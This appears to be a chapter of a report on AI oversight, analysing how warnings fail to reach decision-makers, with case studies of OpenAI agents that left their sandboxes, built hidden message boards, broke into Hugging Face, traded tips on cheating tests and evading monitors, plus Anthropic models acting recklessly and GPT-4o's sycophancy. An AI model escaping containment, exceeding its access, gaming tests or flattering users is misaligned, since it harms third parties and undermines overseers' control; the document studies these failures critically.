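A second route makes a warning more likely to lead to action. Suppose staff can report a problem through their managers, while an outside evaluator watches the same tests and reports separately. If each route works 59 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both fail 17 per cent of the time (0.41 × 0.41), so the warning leads to action 83 per cent of the time. In practice, two routes usually share some steps, which removes much of the benefit.

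| Arrangement | Chance that a warning leads to action |
|---|---|
| One route, five steps that each work 90% of the time | 59% |
| One route, shortened to three such steps | 73% |
| One route, five steps that each work 95% of the time | 77% |
| Two routes with nothing in common | 83% |
| Two routes to the same committee | 75% |
| Two routes from the same observer to the same committee | 70% |

Adding more reporting lines to one committee cannot raise the chance of success above 81 per cent, because the committee still has to decide and someone still has to carry out the decision, and each of these steps works nine times in ten (0.9 × 0.9). Extra lines also bring more false alarms. If the extra reports make people less attentive, so that each step works only eight times in ten, two separate routes together succeed 55 per cent of the time, which is worse than one attentive route.

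These figures are illustrative and assume that each step fails independently. Real failures tend to cluster, since a vaguely worded first report makes every later step harder. At OpenAI in 2026, staff noticed signs of trouble on three occasions before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. If each sign had an independent 59 per cent chance of leading to action, the chance that all three would come to nothing was only about 7 per cent. A shared weakness is a more likely explanation than bad luck, though bad luck is possible, especially as people study this case because it went wrong.

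### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI describes who noticed what in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. In May 2026 the company was training and testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) inside sandboxes. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone. On 12 May one left a note for others on an internal server, which gradually became a message board. Some agents also found ways onto the internet. The table shows how people at the company responded.

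| Date | What people noticed | How they treated it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not public | Not public; training continued |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity | As the product of a known cybersecurity test | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An outage, then signs that someone had taken control of the server | As a security incident | Took the server offline, closed known weaknesses and rebuilt it |
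| 7 July | No new sign | As a problem they had dealt with | Resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | As another company's incident | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new security alert, then a link to Hugging Face | As an incident of OpenAI's own making | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI has not said which team saw the activity in late May or whom that team told. One agent leaving a note could easily have looked like a curiosity. Models in training often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort. People who see such oddities every week will tend to treat the next one as one more thing to fix.

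The internet access is harder to excuse. If an agent gets onto the internet from a sandbox that should have kept it off, anyone can see that the barrier has failed without understanding the agent's reasons. A reasonable person would have told whoever was responsible for the barrier. Perhaps someone did, or the access may not have looked like a breach at the time, because OpenAI allowed internet use for some tasks and the rules varied between tasks.

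On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff, who traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Such a test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, and security teams routinely close alerts they have traced to an authorised exercise, so this one probably looked less worrying. But according to OpenAI, the responders also linked the activity to agents using the server as an improvised message board, which was not part of the exercise.

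The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Who else should know about the problem was a separate question. Stopping a large test is expensive and causes delays, and a junior responder may well hesitate to do it on thin evidence. Telling the people who designed the test that their agents were exchanging messages would have taken only an e-mail. A reasonable person could therefore have let the test run that day and still passed the news on. It is not public whether the staff told the designers.

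The signs on 5 July were much stronger. The server had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had gained administrator access to it. They responded well to the security fault. They took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials, and on 6 July told the software's maker about a weakness they had found.

A security team that finds a break-in asks how the intruder got in and then closes the gap. Here the intruders were the company's own models, and closing one gap did not change their tendency to look for another. Someone needed to ask why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating to get out. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the customer service department made a similar mistake when it misread the engineer's memo.

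The people in charge on 5 July also lacked information that others at OpenAI had. The company acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. A team had seen the board in late May. The responders of 27 June, who worked on the same side of the company as these leaders, had apparently identified it too. The technical report dates from August, however, and may describe the June activity in terms that nobody used at the time. If the responders did identify the board in June, the information did not pass even from one group of incident responders to the next.

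Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, though staff had kept a copy of the server's storage. By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI has not disclosed who decided to resume the tests, or whether that person asked anyone outside the security team. Even a reasonable person who did not know the history would have wanted a senior researcher's opinion before restarting, because models under test had just disabled a shared server.

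The monitoring may have made this division worse. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's systems never alerted the researchers running the test. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July went to security staff, although the researchers were best placed to recognise strange behaviour in a model. The company had made one group responsible for noticing problems and another for understanding them, with no reliable link between the two.

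When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk by OpenAI staff, dates that contact to 16 July, while the technical report gives 17 July. On 19 July, a separate alert led investigators to files the agents had stored, including login credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI passed these on so that Hugging Face could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same event.

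From that point the company moved fast. It blocked the test on 20 July, went public on 21 July, and had teams reporting regularly to top executives. This suggests that warnings could reach OpenAI's top executives once people recognised an incident as serious. In the eight weeks before that, nobody in a position to alert them seems to have connected the warning signs, which closely fits Turner's idea of an incubation period.

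OpenAI draws a similar lesson. It acknowledges that the behaviour of agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a test. The lack of a fitting category is a plausible explanation, but only a partial one. By 5 July the matter was already categorised as a serious security incident, so people did not need better categories to see that something important had gone wrong, although better categories would have helped them see that the models were the problem.

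The SSC appears in the public record only after these events, when an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that the committee was overseeing the company's review. It is still not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier events.

### Hindsight and the pressure to ship

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This cautious wording leaves open whether the staff should have acted on what they knew then, or whether the signals only look important now.

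The company's critics think the staff should have acted. Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable. The team in May did spot the activity, so the failure came slightly later than Jackson and Ford (2026) suggest. They argue in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot it, starting in late May. Sabin (2026) is more accurate, writing in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company both missed signs and failed to act on them.

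The critics are right that people should have looked harder once agents had got past one barrier, because those agents might get past another. This is clearer for 5 July than for 27 June. Hardly anyone on 27 June could have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack another company two weeks later, but it took much less foresight to see that there was reason to look harder.

Nobody outside the company can determine how the staff reasoned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by employees. The report gives the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it. An accident investigator would want to interview the staff before deciding whether they were careless, overloaded or following a sensible rule that didn't fit the situation.

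OpenAI also argues that the software it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the security team had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and another on 5 July. More monitoring makes it more likely that someone notices a problem, but it does little for what happens next unless the people on call know what the alert means and have clear instructions to stop.

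A *New York Times* investigation published on 29 September suggests that the reporting failure was only part of the problem. The Straits Times reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees e-mailed top executives. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the article's opening, which is quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

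This warning reached people who could act on it, and it concerned the safeguard that OpenAI later acknowledged was missing. The article describes the employees as ignored, but executives answered them, so it would be more accurate to say the employees were overruled. A hotline or a second reporting line to management would have made no difference, because management had heard the warning and put the schedule first.

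OpenAI disputes the broader account. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Employees cited in the summary said that president Greg Brockman and head of information security Dane Stuckey made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved.

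Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, concludes that OpenAI should replace its management and that the board should be liable if it does nothing. The published e-mail extracts are not enough to support those conclusions. Executives at a large company receive many complaints about insufficient caution, and OpenAI's may have believed that the sandbox would hold even without monitoring. That would be a bad judgement made in good faith. It would be much more serious if they thought the danger was real and went ahead to meet the release date. The full e-mails might show which happened.

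Executives who have rejected a warning have little reason to pass it on to the directors, since they consider the matter closed. The employees' concern may therefore have reached management but not the SSC, which exists partly to review such decisions. A committee like this needs a way to receive warnings that doesn't depend on the executives who rejected them.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

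In early September Reuters reported that in the spring OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German online encyclopaedia of programming that anyone could edit. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months, swapping tips on how to cheat in tests and avoid human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

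OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) carries Reuters' account that company officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

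It is disputed when OpenAI learned of the agents' activity on the wiki. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack, mainly because visitors from the company's internet addresses had looked at the wiki just before the activity stopped. The Nightingale researchers also think that employees probably saw what was happening and shut it down. It is reasonable to infer that some employees knew, but the evidence that the company's leaders knew is weaker, since an engineer could have followed a link, switched off a faulty training run and told nobody senior. That would not be surprising after what happened with the internal message board. Still, if Mowshowitz is right about the timing, somebody at OpenAI had seen agents cooperating on an outside website before the company restarted its tests on 7 July.

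The later silence is harder to explain as a failure to pass warnings along. Nolan reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, but that does not settle what executives did. According to National CIO Review's *OpenAI Agents Break Out of Testing and Hijack German Wiki*, some OpenAI investigators had wanted to examine the German activity more closely. OpenAI also denied that its legal team had discouraged them.

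OpenAI's own explanation again depends on a distinction between two kinds of information. In a statement on 5 September, it wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents as well as the misalignment properties of its models. By this account, the company was used to publishing what a model tends to do but had no rule for announcing a specific thing a model had done. That may well have been true in the spring. By August, however, OpenAI had spent weeks explaining a very similar episode to the public, and its staff almost certainly saw the connection.

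Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. Refusing to answer is not lying, and a company under investigation may have legal reasons to refuse. But the lack of a disclosure standard cannot explain the refusal, because OpenAI could tell from the question that the information mattered.

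The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but did not say when. Nolan says the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, says that the deadlines in the code of practice OpenAI signed do not cover this kind of event. If she is right, OpenAI could have met every fixed deadline and still not told the Commission for months. Nolan found no American law that required disclosure.

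On 16 September OpenAI published its new reporting framework along with six more incidents, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). So the company had the information and could release it fairly quickly once it decided to. It remains unknown what the SSC knew about the wiki and whether it had any part in the decision to wait.

### When the numbers look good and the testers are uneasy

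A warning can also reach the right people in time and be overruled because nobody can quantify the problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it absurdly flattering. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

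*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's decision to release the update. It had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users, but some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. The company trusted the good test results over a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

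The decision-makers therefore knew the testers were uneasy, but a feeling looked like much weaker evidence than the figures from the user trials. Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position as the testers on the night before Challenger's launch.

OpenAI's figures were also flawed because people tend to like flattery, so a flattering model may score well in a trial that measures how much users like it. The company also found that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. The good results that outweighed the testers' warning may therefore have come partly from the fault the testers had sensed. Decision-makers will miss this if they treat the figures and the testers' impressions as independent evidence.

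It would still be unreasonable to let every vague impression stop a release, because testers often disagree about style and most odd phrasing is harmless. But OpenAI could reasonably have asked the testers what bothered them, turned their answers into a short test, and delayed the release for a few days to run it. The company has since promised to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the figures are good.

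No rule would have forced such a delay. Flattery fits none of the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company had published ten days before the update. The company also thought the update was minor and did not announce it in advance. As with the agents' message board, the problem matched no existing category, so addressing it depended on somebody's initiative. But this time millions of users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI could restore the old model.

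### When nobody knows there is anything to report

Sabin writes that within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the Claude models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

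OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers to reach the internet, but Anthropic's were connected from the start without the testers realising it. Nobody had a warning to pass on, so the quality of the reporting line made no difference. In the arithmetic above, if the first step always fails, the chance that the whole chain works is zero. A second route doesn't help if the person at its start holds the same false belief.

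False beliefs of this sort are hard to correct from the evidence, because a good simulation contains realistic companies, websites and passwords, so a real website looks like careful design. Anthropic found that its models reasoned in roughly this way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned, though it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. A person skimming the logs with the same assumption could easily have made the same mistake.

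The explanation comes from Anthropic itself, and an outsider cannot use it to verify how the misconfiguration came about or whether anyone had raised a doubt. If the explanation is right, the safeguard has to come before anyone reports a concern. Before a test begins, someone can try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. This check works even if everyone involved is convinced that the environment is closed.

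## Reviews that come too late or leave too little time

Checking that a test environment is closed protects people only if somebody does it before the test starts. Most reviews also depend on timing, which can go wrong in three ways. The company may have effectively made its decision before the review begins. The reviewers may have too little time to examine the evidence. They may also apply an outdated rule, because the company revises its rules more slowly than its models improve.

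### After the decision

AI developers have usually placed their strictest reviews just before public release. By then the company has trained and tested the model, and its staff may have used it for weeks. A release review can keep a dangerous model from customers, but it comes too late to stop the model from breaking out of a test or a thief from copying it. A model the company never means to sell may not get a release review.

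This arrangement made more sense when models could only answer questions. A chatbot can do little damage before the public can use it, so release was the first dangerous moment. A model that can run commands and find weaknesses in software may be dangerous as soon as someone tests it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

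OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already covered some internal use, but it applies to tests only if they count as "deployment". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for including the risk from misaligned models inside the company, though it considered the proposed safeguards inadequate.

Outsiders see models even later. METR, the evaluator that OpenAI invited to examine the break-in, publishes its estimate of a model's abilities only once the model is public, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that the companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A regulator who relies on published estimates may therefore judge a company by models that its own engineers have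 already stopped using.

### Days instead of months

Reviewers sometimes rush by choice, as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but more often they rush to meet a launch date. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major model since it had adopted a Preparedness Framework the previous December. The *Washington Post* reported that July that the company had squeezed the new safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

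OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had not skimped on testing but had decided afterwards not to work that way again. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that staff had nine days for the tests, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as medium in its published safety report, and its framework at the time permitted release at that level.

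If that rating was right, the rush did not lead to a wrong decision, but it made mistakes more likely to go unnoticed because testers had less time to double-check their work. The party is limited evidence because the company could have cancelled it, but the invitations suggest that the organisers did not seriously expect the tests to stop the launch.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for testing that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities had been found only after two months. Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its use of automated tests.

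Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that people already know how to run, but it helps less in finding dangers nobody has thought to test for. That may be why some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to find. Even a largely automated test can take longer than a week. To measure one model, METR runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. This should take roughly a day, but equipment fails, tasks turn out to be faulty, and people have to check whether the model cheated, so the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A tester with less than a week probably could not complete even this one measurement to METR's standard.

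### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much extra time can help outside evaluators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describe the terms on which OpenAI admitted them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended, they agreed with OpenAI to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for two days each time.

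| Visit | Data available | What the investigators could tell |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 records of agents' runs and part of the message board; later some 200 more records, and the full message board late on the last day | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same records, with time to study them | The records covered only a minority of the agents' activity, about 30 per cent by OpenAI's later estimate |
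| 15–16 August | About 1,300 records in all | The agents in these records accounted for well over 95 per cent of activity on the main message board |

If the work had ended after two days as planned, the investigators would have had records of less than a third of what the agents did. They rewrote their report substantially after each return visit. Those visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the original agreement gave the investigators no right to come back.

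The data could have arrived late without any stalling by OpenAI, whose engineers had to pick out the relevant runs from tens of thousands while conducting their own investigation. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time, then supplied a narrower but nearly complete set twelve days later. Wijk and colleagues found the company forthcoming and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

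The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation, its planned remedies, and the message boards that agents had used since May. Even with more time, the investigators therefore could not have examined why the early warnings had no effect.

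They also could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, although they were free to describe the terms of the engagement. They stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They knew that a harsh experience might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they disclosed that this influenced their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

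OpenAI saw the investigators' first draft on 1 August, so its managers could use the findings before the company announced new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The public could not use them in time because the investigators published only two days before the restart.

Even a long review can still leave readers unable to check the evidence. METR staff spent several months studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of "unprecedented access" to internal data, including forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers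 had to take much of the support for them on trust.

### What a year between reviews means

Even a review with enough time can apply an outdated rule. To judge how quickly a rule may age, overseers need to measure how fast models improve. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for ten hours.

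Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a company reviews a rule once a year, the models the rule covers just before each review can therefore complete tasks about ten times as long as those at the previous review (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). From 2019 to 2025, when the doubling time was roughly seven months, task length would have risen about threefold between annual reviews.

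| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

The tenfold figure is approximate. METR put the leading horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026, though the later estimate used newer and harder tasks. That is growth of about sevenfold a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10 per cent either way, growth would be between eightfold and thirteenfold a year.

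The time horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to narrow that interval. For a committee deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, this uncertainty matters more than the uncertainty in the trend.

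A tenfold rise in the time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so a tenfold rise now probably represents more progress than it once did.

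The strongest objection to the measure is that it may not describe ordinary work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon had also grown much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. These gaps are a good reason not to apply the tenfold figure to every kind of risk. They are less reassuring about hacking, because breaking into a computer system resembles METR's tasks more closely than running a research project does.

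Some rules become outdated faster than others. A rule that covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power can become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less. If a rule instead takes effect when a model gains a dangerous capability, it still works however soon that happens, provided that someone has already decided what to do next.

### The missing "Critical" safeguards

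OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the second kind of rule. The version of 15 April 2025 described safeguards for High capability but left those for Critical capability, the level above, to a further update, which OpenAI expected to make before any of its models reached that level. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

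OpenAI also promised in the framework to review it at least once a year and potentially update it. The anniversary passed in April 2026 without a new version. Six weeks later, OpenAI published its legal framework but still did not update the older one. On 18 August, it announced that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. In September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the older framework was 17 months old and still had no safeguards for that level.

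OpenAI may have kept its promise of a yearly review, since a review can end without changes, but it did not carry out the planned update in time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that most of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI stressed that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in, so work on them may have begun earlier, but it has published no dated draft.

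OpenAI may have had honest reasons to wait. Writing safeguards for a model nobody has seen involves guesswork, and the company may have expected to have more time. Even at the slower rate of sevenfold a year, though, time horizons would have grown about fourteenfold in the 16 months between the framework and the announcement about Astra. OpenAI also didn't need to see Astra to think of isolating test environments or adding monitoring, two of the measures it chose in August. It could have written them down as provisional requirements in 2025 and corrected the details later.

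Because of the delay, the SAG also had no earlier standard to use when it reviewed Astra. If OpenAI had set one in 2025, before it had a Critical model or a training run waiting, the SAG could have compared the company's precautions with what it had promised. Instead, OpenAI was deciding which precautions were enough while it had a strong interest in the answer.

### The case for speed

Delay also has drawbacks. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, and each month of delay gives other developers time to build something similar. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of a need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. This argument suits a company that wants to release its model, but it can still be right.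 It supports quick access for defenders more strongly than quick release to everyone.

Caution can also use resources that a company might spend on other safety work. OpenAI estimated that its new continuous monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitored, according to eWeek.

Earlier reviews have less evidence. Before training, reviewers can examine plans and forecasts but not what the model does. Managers may later treat approval of those plans as covering dangers that nobody could have seen at the time. Early review works best for decisions that depend little on the particular model, such as whether the test environment is closed and who is watching it.

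A long review can also go out of date before it ends. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that testers often worked on earlier versions of OpenAI's models than the ones OpenAI released. The company said the versions were "basically identical", which may well be true of a version a few days old but is harder to believe of one six months old. A reviewer who asks for six months may therefore end up with a thorough report on a model the company has since changed.

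A company that rewrites its framework every three months may keep up with its models, but its staff would struggle to learn the rules, and each rewrite would be another chance to weaken them. The investigators at OpenAI offered to proceed with partial data, accepting a less complete report so they could work faster. That was sensible because they could say what was missing and correct the report later. Approving a release on partial data is riskier because the company may be unable to undo any harm the release causes.

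### Why the last reviewer faces the most pressure

Someone who reviews a model months before launch can ask for different training, a better test environment or more monitoring, and the engineers can often make the change without moving the launch date. Just before release, the reviewer may only be able to approve the model or delay it. Delay is harder by then because the company has announced a date, customers have made plans, and a competitor may be about to launch.

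Suppose that releasing a model with a serious fault would do 100 units of harm, and that one more week of tests would certainly reveal the fault. The week is justified if the chance of a fault, multiplied by 100, is greater than the harm from the delay. Early in the project, a week's delay might do 2 units of harm, so any chance of a fault above 2 per cent justifies it. Just before launch, the delay might do 20 units of harm, so the chance has to exceed 20 per cent. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance should therefore ask for the week early on but approve the model without it just before launch, on the same evidence. If the extra tests would find the fault only half the time, the two thresholds double to 4 and 40 per cent.

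The reviewer in this example is honest and weighs the consequences correctly. Real reviewers face further pressure to approve. A delay is certain to burden colleagues they know, while the harm from a launch is uncertain and may fall on strangers. If they delay a launch and the tests find nothing, people will remember the wasted week, but nobody will notice if they approve a safe model on little evidence.

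A week's delay should matter very little when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If the harm were 10,000 units, even the late delay would be justified whenever the chance of harm was above 0.2 per cent. But reviewers can rarely tell a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, and when they can't, the only definite number they have is the launch date.

In principle, OpenAI's charter removes part of this pressure, because a director on the SSC should ignore lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a release, but should still consider what users would lose by waiting for the model. The committee has delayed releases by asking for more data before its final review, which is easier while the launch date can still move. Managers usually choose that date, and by announcing it before the review is complete they make any delay more disruptive, even if they only meant to let customers plan ahead.

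## Decisions an oversight body cannot make stick

An oversight body can have the right to make a decision and still fail to get it carried out. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, as its rules allowed. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Altman later said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this "its own kind of governance failure", as California Insider reported in its coverage of the 2026 trial.

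### Five days in November

After several directors left in 2023, the board had six members, and four votes were enough to remove Altman. The six were Altman, chairman Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had spent at least a year considering whether to remove Altman, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to him.

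The directors began discussing Altman's removal in early autumn 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). In October Altman tried to get Toner off the board because she had co-written a research paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Several people told Bloomberg that he misrepresented directors' views to one another in the process, for instance by claiming McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go. OpenAI replied that Altman remembered these conversations very differently. Sutskever then sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

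| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Four directors sign a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They tell Murati that night. |
| Friday 17 November | The four dismiss Altman on a video call, then tell Brockman he is losing his board seat. Microsoft, the main investor, hears minutes before the public. Brockman resigns. |
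| Saturday 18 November | The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, tells staff that the cause was a breakdown in communication and not malfeasance. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks about Altman's return fail. The directors stand by their decision and replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research group there, and offers to take OpenAI's other staff. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees are soon threatening to follow. Sutskever signs their letter. |
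| Tuesday 21 November | The directors agree to reinstate Altman under a new board consisting of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. |

In its announcement on the Friday, the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. On the Sunday, the directors wrote to staff that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, again without giving an example.

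Before the dismissal, the directors kept quiet because they expected Altman to stop them. Sutskever said he had not shown Altman the memo because, if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has given a similar reason for telling almost nobody except the board's lawyers. Secrecy was sensible if Altman was as manipulative as they believed, but it also meant that they could not test their evidence on him or find out how the staff and Microsoft would react.

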